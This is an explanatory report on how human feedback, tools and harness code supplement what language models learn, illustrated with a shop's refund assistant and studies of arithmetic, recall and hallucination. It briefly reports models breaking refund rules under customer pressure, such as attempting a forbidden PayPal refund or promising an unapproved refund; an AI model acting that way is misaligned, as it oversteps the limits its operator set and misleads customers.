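# Human feedback, external tools and hand-written code as supplements to learned model behaviour

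## What a trained model learns and three ways to add to it

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Developers set its behaviour mostly by training, which means adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the network predicts a very large collection of existing text well. The method is attractive because developers do not have to write down the rules of grammar or the capitals of the world. However, the training text lacks some information the model may need. Text from the internet does not establish which of two correct answers a customer would prefer, and it cannot include an order the customer placed this morning.

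Builders fill these gaps in three ways. They collect human judgements of the model's responses and train the model on them. They connect the model to tools, such as a database or a calculator. They also write ordinary programs that control what text reaches the model and what happens to its output. In this report, a supplement is anything of this kind that builders add to provide what the model did not learn from data.

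Systems that combine learned and hand-written parts came fairly late. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s consisted of if-then rules that programmers wrote after interviewing specialists. Similar rules engines still screen payments for fraud, and OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* likens them to a checklist. Learned systems then took over one task after another. *BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes this change in customer service, where firms first matched questions against a curated list of answers, then trained dialogue systems, and now deploy language models that call tools. Belle's *Beyond Large Language Models* describes two combined systems in mathematics, Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof, in which a neural network guides the search for a proof and a symbolic engine enforces the logic. People in the field disagree about how much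 of the hand-written part better models will make unnecessary.

### How developers make a language model

The first stage is pretraining. A program cuts text into tokens, pieces about the size of a word or part of a word, and the network learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Even SmolLM3, a small model, was trained on 11.2 trillion tokens of web text, mathematics and code, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026). Before training, developers remove menus and duplicate pages and try to filter out hateful or private material, with mixed results.

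Training raises the sum

L = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

where uᵢ is the token at position i, k is the number of earlier tokens that the network takes into account, and Θ stands for the weights. In words: at every position the training program looks up the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next, and nudges the weights to make it higher. No human labels anything at this stage, since the text supplies its own right answers. The idea is old. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) traces it to Markov and then to Shannon, who in 1948 proposed predicting the next character from a look-up table of counts.

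According to *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026), a network that could represent any function would score best by reproducing the frequencies in its corpus. Suppose the words "a refund takes several" are followed by "days" in 70 cases out of 100 and by "weeks" in 30. The best prediction is then 70% "days" and 30% "weeks", however long refunds take at any particular shop. Real networks cannot store all these frequencies, and most long passages never recur, so they have to generalise from similar passages. In doing so, they learn a great deal of grammar, fact and reasoning ability.

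Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does little else. Lambert (2026) shows this in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which had received further training, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

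Lambert divides that further training into three kinds. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue next-token prediction on examples of questions with good answers. In preference fine-tuning, they use human judgements about which response is better, usually through a reward model, a second model that scores responses. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem, for example, and training makes correct answers more likely. The recipe keeps changing. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes a single three-step pipeline in 2022 and, for some 2026 models, more than ten specialist models whose abilities developers distil into one.

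Then the developers freeze the weights, and people use the model. To generate text, the program that serves the model turns the prompt into tokens and feeds them to the network, which returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one, often with some randomness, appends it, and feeds the longer text back in. It repeats this until it picks a special end marker or the text reaches a length limit. During pretraining the network always continued from the true text, even when it had predicted something else, but now it continues from its own output, so an early mistake becomes part of the text it uses to predict later tokens.

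The model also retains nothing from one call to the next. Van Duijn and colleagues write it as a function, f(p) → a, from a prompt to an answer. A chatbot seems to remember a conversation because the program around the model resends the earlier turns with each new message.

### What the training leaves out

An imaginary online shop illustrates the gaps. Its assistant, a language model with some software around it, handles 1,000 refund requests a day. Shazal and Koen (2026), writing for Anthropic, which sells the underlying model, report in *A guide to the anatomy of effective commerce agents* that retailers, marketplaces and travel firms have similar assistants in production. Suppose the shop's model works from its weights and the prompt alone.

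A model trained only on next-token prediction would first have trouble choosing between acceptable answers. Suppose a customer writes that a birthday present arrived broken. One reply states the return procedure in two lines, and another apologises before stating the same procedure. Both are correct, and both styles are common in the corpus. Lambert gives a similar example in which someone is panicking about a presentation. One reply tells the person to stop overthinking, while the other first acknowledges that the situation is stressful. Next-token prediction favours whichever style is more frequent in comparable text. Most people could quickly pick the reply they prefer but would struggle to write down the rule behind their choice, so builders collect comparisons between replies.

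*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) found that models were more accurate on facts mentioned in more pretraining documents, and estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on rare facts. Growth has since solved much of the problem of storing facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could complete it when given the article up to that point, and as recalled only if the model correctly answered all four questions about it, in two phrasings and from both directions. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall 26–34% without written reasoning and 11–12% with it.

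Recall was worst for rare facts. Of the facts Gemini 3 Pro had stored, it recalled 84.6% of those from the most visited pages and 63.3% of those from the least visited. The four-question test is strict, so a single ordinary question would fail less often than these figures suggest. But developers favour text like Wikipedia in training, and storage is probably worse for more obscure material. Models also commonly recall only some of the correct answers. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), which used little-known facts with several documented answers, the three strongest models almost always produced at least one answer, but even the best open-weight model with over a trillion parameters produced the complete set 52.38% of the time.

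Most of this hardly matters for the shop, because the facts it needs were never in the corpus and better recall can't supply them. A return policy that changed last week is newer than the data. Whether a parcel has arrived is private as well as new, and the answer may change by the evening.

Trained models also make mistakes in exact calculation. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of 2025 to add pairs of random numbers, with 100 pairs at each length from one digit to a hundred. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer for every model that worked without running code. Most mistakes were of two types: the model shifted one number sideways by a few places, or it got a borderline carry wrong. These made up 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors and 62.9% of GPT-5's. Tokenization accounts for some of the errors. GPT-5's tokenizer splits a number into groups of three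 digits, and GPT-5 did noticeably better when the length was a multiple of three. The carry errors looked independent, so with n borderline columns and a chance p of an error in each, the chance of a correct sum is (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 1% and n = 20, that is about 82%.

A shop's sums are short, so the assistant would make mistakes much less often than this, but letting it run code is still an easy fix. A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code got nearly everything right, and its remaining errors came from not running any code or from miscopying the result. Van Duijn and colleagues describe more generally how a model can often write a correct algorithm but make mistakes when it carries out the steps itself.

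The last gap is in following rules that must never be broken, and for a business it is perhaps the most expensive. Writing a rule into the prompt does not guarantee that the model will follow it. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a retail assistant whose prompt allowed refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card. A simulated customer who had paid by credit card demanded the refund on PayPal and threatened to complain, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted it. Across the tests, Sonnet 4.5 kept to the rules 77.4% of the time and GPT-5 83.7%. Both figures rose to 100% when a program checked each proposed action against the rules before it ran. That result is almost guaranteed, since the program blocks any action that breaks a rule as written. The more informative result is that the checks did not lower Sonnet 4.5's task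 completion rate, which was 75.2% with them and 71.8% without.

Newer models have not closed this gap. Zhao and colleagues set 50 long tasks from a payments company and counted a run as a success only if it reached the goal and followed every rule along the way. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 64.0% of runs and GPT-6 Sol in 61.3%, though some runs failed only because the task was unfinished. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured outcomes and compliance with procedure separately. In 840 runs of customer-service tasks by seven models, 69.3% reached the right outcome, but only 13.8% also followed the required procedure, such as giving a legally required notice. The 13.8% figure should be treated with some caution because a language model judged the wording of the replies, and its verdicts were right 88% of the time on a sample reviewed by an expert.

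### Where each supplement acts

Feedback changes the model's weights before anyone uses it. People compare responses to the same prompt, and training makes responses like the preferred ones more probable. Pretraining works token by token, but people judge whole responses, so feedback can train qualities such as warmth that no single word conveys. Feedback has two inherent limits. First, the judges see only the text, and, as *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) points out, nobody at this stage examines the model's internal states. Second, training only shifts probabilities, so it slightly affects every later conversation but guarantees nothing about any one of them.

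Tools do not change the model's weights. The model writes a structured request, a program executes it, and the model continues from text that now includes the result. This can give the model recent information, such as an order record as little as a minute old. Some tools also change things outside the model, for example by issuing a payment.

Hand-written code controls what goes into the model and what happens to its output. Van Duijn and colleagues call the program that runs the model its harness, and define an agent as the model plus the harness. The harness assembles the prompt, executes or refuses the model's requests, and decides when to stop or bring in a person. In Yu and colleagues' default set-up, for example, the model can only draft an action such as a bank dispute. The harness submits the draft once the customer has confirmed it and the details match. These steps happen in the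 same order whatever the model outputs.

| Supplement | What it changes | When it acts | Who writes it | In the refund assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | The weights | Before use, in training | People who compare responses | A suitable tone |
| Tool | The text the model works from, and sometimes outside records | During use, when the model calls it | Programmers write the tool; the model writes each call | Order records |
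| Hand-written code | What goes in, what may come out, what happens next | During use, on every request | Programmers | A refund limit |

The rows overlap somewhat. Developers train models to call tools, so whether a model looks something up depends partly on its weights. Hand-written code can also change the weights if a program that checks answers supplies a training reward.

### The refund assistant

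The shop rents a model whose developer has already done large-scale preference training. Its own staff compare pairs of draft replies so that further training can bring the tone closer to the shop's. A lookup tool takes an order number and returns the items, prices, payment method and delivery date. A firm rule in the harness lets the assistant refund up to $100 and sends anything above that to a member of staff.

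A sentence in the prompt would take only a minute to write, but enforcing the $100 limit in code is more reliable because the harness only has to compare two numbers. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 daily requests ask for more than $100, and that the model follows the prompt instruction 98% of the time. The shop would then overpay about once a day, and more often once customers find out which wording works.

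The comparison covers only the payment. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a similar support-desk task, in which the assistant may offer a small credit, a larger refund needs an approval that does not exist, and the customer insists. One of the wrong replies promises the refund anyway. The shop's harness would block the payment but not the promise, unless somebody also writes a check on outgoing messages or trains the model not to make such promises. The limit also depends on the lookup. If the tool returns somebody else's order, a wrong refund of $60 passes.

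## Testing what a model can do unaided

Suppose the shop's assistant quotes a refund of $84.10 when the right amount is $94.10. The model may be unreliable at arithmetic and have added the item prices wrongly. It may lack information, such as the current price of one item. Or it may have learned a general rule about refunding delivery charges but failed to apply it. A calculator would help only if the arithmetic was at fault, so builders need to test the model by itself before they add anything.

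### Setting up the test

The first step is to switch off every tool. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) note in *Close enough?* that commercial models often use tools for larger calculations, so testers should connect to the model directly, with no tools available, rather than through a consumer app. Written reasoning can stay on, since the model produces it without outside help, but testers should record the reasoning setting and the limit on output length. A model that reaches that limit halfway through a long sum fails for a different reason from one that finishes with the wrong answer.

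The next step is to vary the difficulty along one dimension and hold everything else fixed. This is hard because different sources of difficulty can increase together. *Beyond Accuracy*, an algebra study of April 2026, found that accuracy collapsed once expressions passed about 200 tokens, but attributes the collapse to the deeper nesting and longer chains of operations in long expressions rather than to length itself. The size of the numbers mattered a lot in multiplication and much less in addition.

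The test problems should also resemble the real task. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) compared models on bare number tasks and word problems. With minimal reasoning, Gemini 3 got 92.5% of the shorter bare tasks right but only 26.4% of the word problems. GPT-5.4 got 76.6% of the shorter bare tasks right and 96.8% of the word problems. A shop choosing a model to read customers' emails would have picked the wrong one if it had tested only bare number tasks.

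Testers need enough problems to estimate a model's error rate. If a model makes no mistakes on 20 problems, its true error rate could still be around 14%, because a model with that error rate has about a 5% chance of getting all 20 right (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). If it makes no mistakes on 100 problems, the same calculation gives an error rate of about 3%.

Repeated attempts at the same problem can help distinguish a model that is unreliable from one that lacks the ability to solve it. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight models 32 attempts at each arithmetic problem. Some models with similar accuracy on the first attempt differed widely in how many problems they solved at least once. If a model has chance a of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of K independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − a)ᴷ. Two models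 could therefore both average 50% on single attempts but get very different results over 32. A model with an even chance on every problem would almost certainly solve them all at least once, while a model that always solves the same half and never solves the rest would stay at 50%. A program that recognises correct answers could pick them out from the first model's attempts, but it would not help the second model with the problems it never solves.

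The last step is to sort the errors by type. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), offers broad categories. The most useful one here is probably robustness, which covers cases where the model answers correctly but changes its answer when someone rewords the question slightly. For exact tasks, testers can do better by asking what specific mistake would have produced each wrong answer.

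### Sorting the errors in long addition

In *AI-rithmetic*, a February 2026 study of addition, Bie and colleagues sent each model the prompt "What is A + B? Write just the answer." Their grading was lenient. A program removed commas and picked out the run of digits closest to the true sum, so a reply with two answers counted as correct if either was right. Even so, most 2025 models already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits.

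One common mistake was to misalign the numbers. For example, the correct sum of 555,555 and 123,456 is 679,011, but a model that shifts the first number one place to the left effectively adds 5,555,550 and 123,456 and gets 5,679,006. To find such cases, the researchers computed the sum for every shift of up to ten places in either direction, and counted a match if at least the first six digits agreed with the model's answer. A random answer would pass this test about 0.002% of the time.

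The other common mistake was a wrong carry in a borderline column, meaning one that adds up to 9 or 10. In 11 + 19 the units add up to 10, so the tens digit of the answer should be 3, but a model that misses the carry writes 2. A model can also make the opposite mistake and carry when a column adds up to only 9. People avoid these mistakes by working from right to left. A model that writes only the answer has to write the leftmost digit before any of the columns that decide whether a carry arrives.

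The two types account for 87.9% of the errors of Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly got carries wrong. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, misalignment was the bigger problem. The size of the shift suggests that tokenization contributes to misalignment. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, whose tokenizers group digits in threes, tended to shift numbers by three places, while the Gemini models, which seem to use one token per digit, tended to shift them by one. GPT-5 was also more accurate at lengths divisible by three, which is consistent with this explanation. A 12-digit number fills four tokens exactly, but a 13-digit number leaves one digit in its own token. Splitting every number into single digits would probably not solve the problem, because the models that do so misaligned numbers more often overall.

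### How small errors add up

Wrong carries allow a simple estimate of how accuracy falls with length. If the errors are independent and each borderline column goes wrong with probability p, the chances of getting the n columns right multiply:

P(correct) = (1 − p)ⁿ

For random numbers, we can find n by counting digit pairs. Of the 100 possible pairs, 10 add up to 9 and 9 add up to 10, so about 19% of columns are borderline. Carries from the right change which columns are borderline, but not the percentage. A 40-digit sum therefore has 7.6 borderline columns on average, and a 100-digit sum has 19. If p were 0.02, for example, the model would get about 86% of 40-digit sums and 68% of 100-digit sums right. Misaligned numbers would lower both percentages further.

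Bie and colleagues tested the assumption that carry errors are independent. They took sums with exactly 15 borderline columns, which are typically about 75 digits long, and looked at where the first carry error fell. They set p for each model to match its overall rate of carry errors. If errors are independent, the chance that the first one comes after exactly i correct borderline columns is p(1 − p)ⁱ. Gemma 3 27B followed this pattern closely and the others roughly. Several models were more accurate than predicted at the last borderline column.

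The same formula gives the task length at which a model succeeds half the time: n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − p), or about 0.69/p, where p is the error rate per step. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derived it in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* for any task in which a single error causes failure. The length is 34 steps when p is 2% and 69 steps when p is 1%. So two models that score 98% and 99% on a short test can differ by a factor of two in how long a task they can finish.

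However, errors are often not independent. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right. Without written reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. The researchers then planted wrong totals in the conversation history, and the more they planted, the more new errors the models made. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned in writing did not. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of longer agent tasks, also describes failures that cluster at particular stages.

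The estimate can also be too pessimistic. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) compared sums with different carry patterns. Sums with a carry in every column were the easiest, at 96.8–100% accuracy. The hardest, at 65.6–73.8%, had digits that looked as if they would produce a long chain of carries but did not. The formula therefore works best as a first guess, followed by a test at the length the application needs.

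### Multiplication, and newer models

Multiplying two four-digit numbers requires 16 products of single digits, and multiplying two 20-digit numbers requires 400, all of which have to be added up in the right places. UChicago News' *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* attributes the difficulty to the model having to store these partial products until it uses them.

Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, measured the difficulty of a multiplication problem by its "arithmetic load", the total number of digits times the number of non-zero digits. The load is 16 (4 × 4) for 47 × 36 and 64 (8 × 8) for two four-digit numbers without zeros. By their fitted curves, accuracy on typed numbers fell to 50% at a load of about 53 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 69 for GPT-5.4 and 70 for Grok 4.20. They also presented the same problems as images and audio. On separate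 checks, the models read the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time, which rules out misreading as the main cause of the errors.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did far better than the other models. It made no mistakes up to a load of 100, and its accuracy began to fall only around 360, which corresponds to multiplying two ten-digit numbers. It also produced at least ten times as much output as the others, so part of the gap probably comes from how much each model wrote before it answered.

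Bolton and colleagues gave five small models 16,991 multiplications of numbers with up to four digits and limited output to ten tokens, which left no room for working. Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4% right. Its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average, which would be a problem for a shop because nobody would notice the errors by eye. When the tens digit was wrong, it still had the correct parity 92.7% of the time, against about 44% by chance. In the highest columns, most wrong digits were off by one. Models from the Llama and Gemma families did not show the parity pattern.

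The strongest models have since improved greatly. In *Beyond Accuracy*, every model tested failed at multiplying 15-digit numbers. By June, according to the informal check *LLM Mental Math*, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 of their multiplications right, up to nine digits by nine. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) then set 220 problems, 20 at each length, covering sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 217 correctly, Claude Opus 5.5 216 and Gemini 4 Argon 207. The models almost certainly worked unaided, since Mohsenvand contrasts their scores with exact calculation by tools.

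All three models got every product right, and all their errors were on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. Gemini 4 Argon missed about a third of these 40 sums. If GPT-6.1 Sol's three errors were all wrong carries, its p would be roughly 0.06%, far below the 2% in the illustration above. Its wrong answers looked just like its right ones, complete and well within the output limit. Weaker models did much worse. Five open-weight models solved only 149 to 199 problems, mostly because they ran out of tokens on the long ones, and Qwen3.5-27B solved 121.

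None of this would matter for a refund assistant that runs on one of the leading models of late 2026 and only has to add a few prices. A shop that chooses a small model to save money should test that model, because the leading models' scores are a poor guide to its performance.

### What written reasoning adds

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed number of layers. Each layer can do many calculations in parallel, but the number of steps the model can do in sequence depends on the number of layers. The model therefore has the same number of sequential steps available before it writes the next token, whether a sum has three digits or 300.

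Written reasoning gets around this limit. Every token the model writes becomes part of its input, so an intermediate result can go through all the layers again. According to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) found in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that a transformer's power grows with the number of steps it may write. If that number can grow as a polynomial of the input length (as its square or cube, for example), transformers can solve exactly the problems in the class P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in a polynomial number of steps.

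This theory is about what some setting of the weights could do, but training may not find that setting. Addition seems to be an example. Bie and colleagues observe that a transformer can in principle add exactly, and *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) demonstrates this for numbers of up to 30 digits. An AI agent wrote an addition procedure directly into the weights of two small Qwen models, and in all ten sessions the result solved every test problem, with 100 problems at each length. When one of these models was trained on the same practice material, its accuracy fell as the numbers grew. Errors in long addition are therefore probably due more to what training happened to produce than to a limit on the network's size.

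Written reasoning helps most on longer problems. When Ni switched Gemini 3 from minimal to extended reasoning, accuracy on inputs longer than each task's normal range rose from 63.4% to 85.0%, while the average request grew from 293 tokens to 6,247. On shorter inputs, accuracy fell from 92.5% to 86.4%. Sinha and colleagues found larger effects when they asked for many steps of the running total in a single reply. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps when it had to answer directly, while R1, its reasoning version, handled more than 100 and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

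Written reasoning also makes a model harder to certify. Mohsenvand proved that if a model can read its earlier steps at each new step, no finite set of tests is enough, because for any such set some possible model passes every test and then errs on a longer problem. The proof doesn't show that real models fail this way, but it does mean that a perfect score on 100-digit problems is only indirect evidence about 1,000-digit ones.

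### Arithmetic slips and research mathematics

The models make these errors even though they can do advanced mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that a model that had already helped to solve long-open mathematics problems scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult problems. Bolton and colleagues open their paper on failed multiplications by listing AI's research achievements, including proofs of some Erdős conjectures and of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

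Some of these results are not comparable with the addition tests because the systems had help. Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, normally lets models run Python code, so the 98% was probably not an unaided score. The work on Erdős conjectures used formal proof search, in which a program checks each proof. Bolton and colleagues do not report whether OpenAI's system used tools on Navier–Stokes, so that proof is evidence of what AI can do, but not necessarily of what a model can do alone.

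The two kinds of task also differ in how many failures they allow. A researcher needs only one good proof and can discard any number of failed attempts. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 100 independent attempts give a 99.4% chance of at least one success, though somebody or something must be able to recognise it. In the addition tests, the model had one attempt, and a single wrong digit made the answer wrong. A model that is excellent at finding ideas can still make an error once in a thousand routine steps, and one such error is enough to fail an addition test.

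### Missing knowledge and the habit of guessing

Written reasoning can't supply a fact that the model never learned. The sensible reply is "I don't know", but models often give a confident wrong answer, called a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) asked three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and none gave the right title or year.

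Their analysis attributes part of the problem to pretraining, and it would apply even if every training document were accurate. A model can learn to spell words it has rarely seen because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't. If a person's birthday appeared at most once in the training text, the model has little basis for telling the right date from the other 364. It still learns to produce a date after the words "was born on", because the training text almost always does. The theory implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

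*Innovation* (2026) points out that the earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala has no standard of truth beyond the training documents. For a model trained on Wikipedia, any statement that is not in Wikipedia counts as a hallucination, even if it is true. The theory explains why models produce unsupported statements, but testers still have to find out which of them are false.

Later training could teach models to decline to answer, but the usual tests discourage it. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with 10% confidence in a date gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by declining, so developers who tune a model for such tests will end up with one that guesses. If a wrong answer instead loses k points, guessing with confidence q gains q − (1 − q)k points on average, which is positive only if q is greater than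 k/(1 + k). With a penalty of one point, a model should answer only when its confidence is above 50%.

Artificial Analysis scores its factual knowledge test, AA-Omniscience, roughly as follows: correct answers raise a model's score, wrong answers lower it by the same amount, and declining to answer leaves it unchanged. The firm also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate, which is the share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Its November 2026 note *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* put this rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its October note *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* gave 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The reasoning setting may also affect the rate, since the firm's *All evaluations* page lists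 Carbon at 4% on medium effort.

These rates are shares of the questions a model doesn't get right, not of all its answers. A model that gets 80% of the questions right and guesses on half of the rest gives 10 wrong answers per 100 questions. Another that gets 50% right and guesses on a tenth of the rest gives five wrong answers and declines 45 times. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. A shop with staff available to take over when the model declines might well prefer the second.

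### Telling the three diagnoses apart

The simplest way to separate missing knowledge from poor computation is to put the facts into the prompt. In their running-total experiment, Sinha and colleagues supplied every number and told the model which ones to add, so missing knowledge and bad planning could not explain the errors. The shop's staff can do the same by pasting in the order, the prices and the refund policy. If the assistant now gives $94.10, it was missing a fact. If it still gives $84.10, they can vary the number of items in the order and see whether the error rate changes.

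Facts that a model has stored but fails to recall are harder to detect, because from outside they look like facts it never learned. Testers can sometimes tell the two apart by rewording the question, reversing it, allowing written reasoning, or supplying the beginning of a document that contains the fact. Written reasoning alone may be enough, since it removed more than half of these recall failures for the two strongest models that Calderon and colleagues tested. One correct answer in ten attempts is weak evidence that the model has stored a fact, because it could be a lucky guess, especially when there are few plausible answers. Testers should therefore include some questions whose answers the model cannot have learned, such as last week's change to the returns policy, and compare how often it gets each kind right.

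A model can appear to fail at recall for two other reasons. Training it to decline when unsure may make it withhold answers that would mostly have been right. Testers can check for this by asking for its best guess. Some models stop giving answers they can produce without a tool once one is available, which is another reason to start testing with every tool switched off.

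## Choosing between human feedback, a tool and code

Once tests have shown why an assistant fails, builders can choose a supplement by asking five questions about the gap:

1. Can somebody write the requirement as an exact rule? If so, code can enforce it.
2. Does an exact procedure already exist, as it does for addition? If so, a program should carry it out.
3. Does the model lack information from outside? If so, it needs a lookup tool.
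4. Can people recognise a good answer without being able to define one? If so, preference feedback can make such answers more likely.
5. Would a better prompt or a newer model close the gap more cheaply?

Of the three, builders should consider code first because it gives the same result every time. Before they build anything, though, they should test whether a better prompt or a newer model closes the gap, whatever the gap is, because that is usually the quickest option to test.

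### Exact rules

A rule suits code if a program can check it against data it can read, as with "No refunds above $100". A program cannot check "Be generous to loyal customers" unless somebody defines "generous" and "loyal". Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) add in *Reason Less, Verify More* that code helps only where the tool does not already enforce the rule. They used τ²-bench, a benchmark in which a simulated customer talks to an agent that can change records. For the airline version, they wrote four checks that compared each proposed change with the airline's data. GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, because a forbidden change leaves the booking in the wrong state, which counts as a failure. The result comes from five runs per task, and the researchers did not repeat the experiment. In a retail version, where the tools already refuse many forbidden changes, extra checks brought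 no improvement.

A coded rule can be wrong. Reddy and colleagues compared the actions their checks blocked with the reference solutions. Their check on cancellations was right all 161 times it blocked an action, but a check on baggage was wrong 40 times out of 42.

Many business rules also depend on the conversation. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) lists 43 requirements for the same airline, 29 of which depend on the dialogue or on earlier lookups, such as whether the customer has confirmed a booking. Code without access to the dialogue raised the share of tasks that GPT 5.4 completed in all four attempts from 46% to 52%, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's share from 72% to 58%, mainly by blocking legitimate changes. A separate model call given the whole conversation raised GPT 5.4's share to 58% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's to 78%.

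Code can cover some of these requirements if it keeps a record of what the customer has agreed to. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used a language model to turn written policies into coded rules, including one that required confirmation before a change. Violations fell from 66.3% to 2.6% of an airline agent's changes, and from 30.8% to 6.9% of a retail agent's. If one confirmation may cover several changes, the starting figures are only 36.8% and 13.6%. The airline agent also made only a third as many changes, because the code blocked so many.

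The machine-written rules needed checking too. When the researchers switched off their automatic checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work. One retail rule blocked actions, including the two lookups that identify customers, until the agent had identified the customer.

### Exact procedures and outside information

If every request needs the same calculation, the harness can run it. If only some do, a tool lets the model decide when to use it. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to judge whether a tool is worth adding. The gain from a tool is the model's score with it minus its score without it, and a call is worthwhile only if the expected gain is worth more than the call costs. If scores range from 0 to 1, a model that scores s₀ without the tool can gain at most 1 − s₀. A model that already adds up a few prices almost perfectly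 therefore has little to gain from a calculator.

A tool's average gain can be much smaller than the gain from using it only where it helps. Wu and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to describe things that people had mentioned in real chats. It scored 0.85 without web search and 0.86 when it had to search every time. Searching only where it helped would have given 0.94, but that figure requires hindsight. When GPT-5.5 decided for itself whether to search, it scored 0.85.

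A lookup is usually better than training for facts that change. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) notes that facts held in the weights are hard to update or trace to a source. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026) compared training on other people's records with looking up the user's own records on seven personalisation tasks. Training alone beat lookup alone on six of them, by 3 to 19 points. The seventh task was to identify which of two papers a user had cited, with only the user's earlier work as a clue. Training scored 53.6% and lookup 54.9%, against 50% for guessing, but the two together scored 71.6%. The combination was best on every task, probably because training taught the model how to do the task and the records supplied details about the user.

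### Judgements that nobody can write down

For subjective choices such as the tone of a reply, OpenAI's *Model optimization* guide recommends preference training. The shop would have to pay people to compare many pairs of replies, and it could not correct a mistake by editing a line of text.

Training also ties the shop to a particular model and dataset. *From Confusion to Clarity* (2026) tested sorting products into categories and found that fine-tuning worked best with clean, plentiful data and stable inputs. Accuracy dropped sharply when the data were noisy or scarce, and the models had to be retrained when the categories changed. These were small classifiers trained on labelled examples, so the results apply only loosely to preference training.

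A supplier may also withdraw the service. OpenAI has closed its fine-tuning platform to new users and will run tuned models only until it retires their base models, according to its *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide. A forum post, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, quotes an email that gives active customers until 6 January 2027 to start training jobs. A shop that wanted to train a model after that would need another supplier or an open-weight model.

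### Better prompts and newer models

OpenAI's stated reason for closing the platform, quoted by the software company Tessl, is that newer models follow instructions and formats much better. OpenAI has an interest in saying so because it sells those models, but the claim is plausible for things like format and house style. Builders can test the claim in an afternoon by rewriting the prompt, adding a few examples and running the same test problems on the old and new models.

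Instructions are less dependable for firm rules. GPT-5.2 had the airline's policy in its prompt, but in 43 of 250 runs it still proposed at least one change that the coded checks blocked. Reddy and colleagues did not try stronger wording, which might have prevented some of these cases. Kang and colleagues tried a similar approach, returning each proposed change to GPT 5.4 and telling it to review the change against the policy and a checklist. The share of tasks it completed in all four attempts rose from 46% to 50%, compared with 58% when a separate call to the same model did the checking.

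The table gives a rough guide to the trade-offs for an assistant like the shop's.

| Option | Cost to build | Cost per use | Added delay | Typical failure | How to change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better prompt | Hours | A few more tokens | Very little | The model sometimes ignores it | Edit the text and retest |
| Newer model | Retesting | Higher or lower than before | Depends on the model | Prompts that suited the old model stop working | Wait for the supplier, or switch |
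| Code | Days or weeks | Almost nothing | Very little | It blocks legitimate requests or misses unforeseen ones | Edit the rule and retest |
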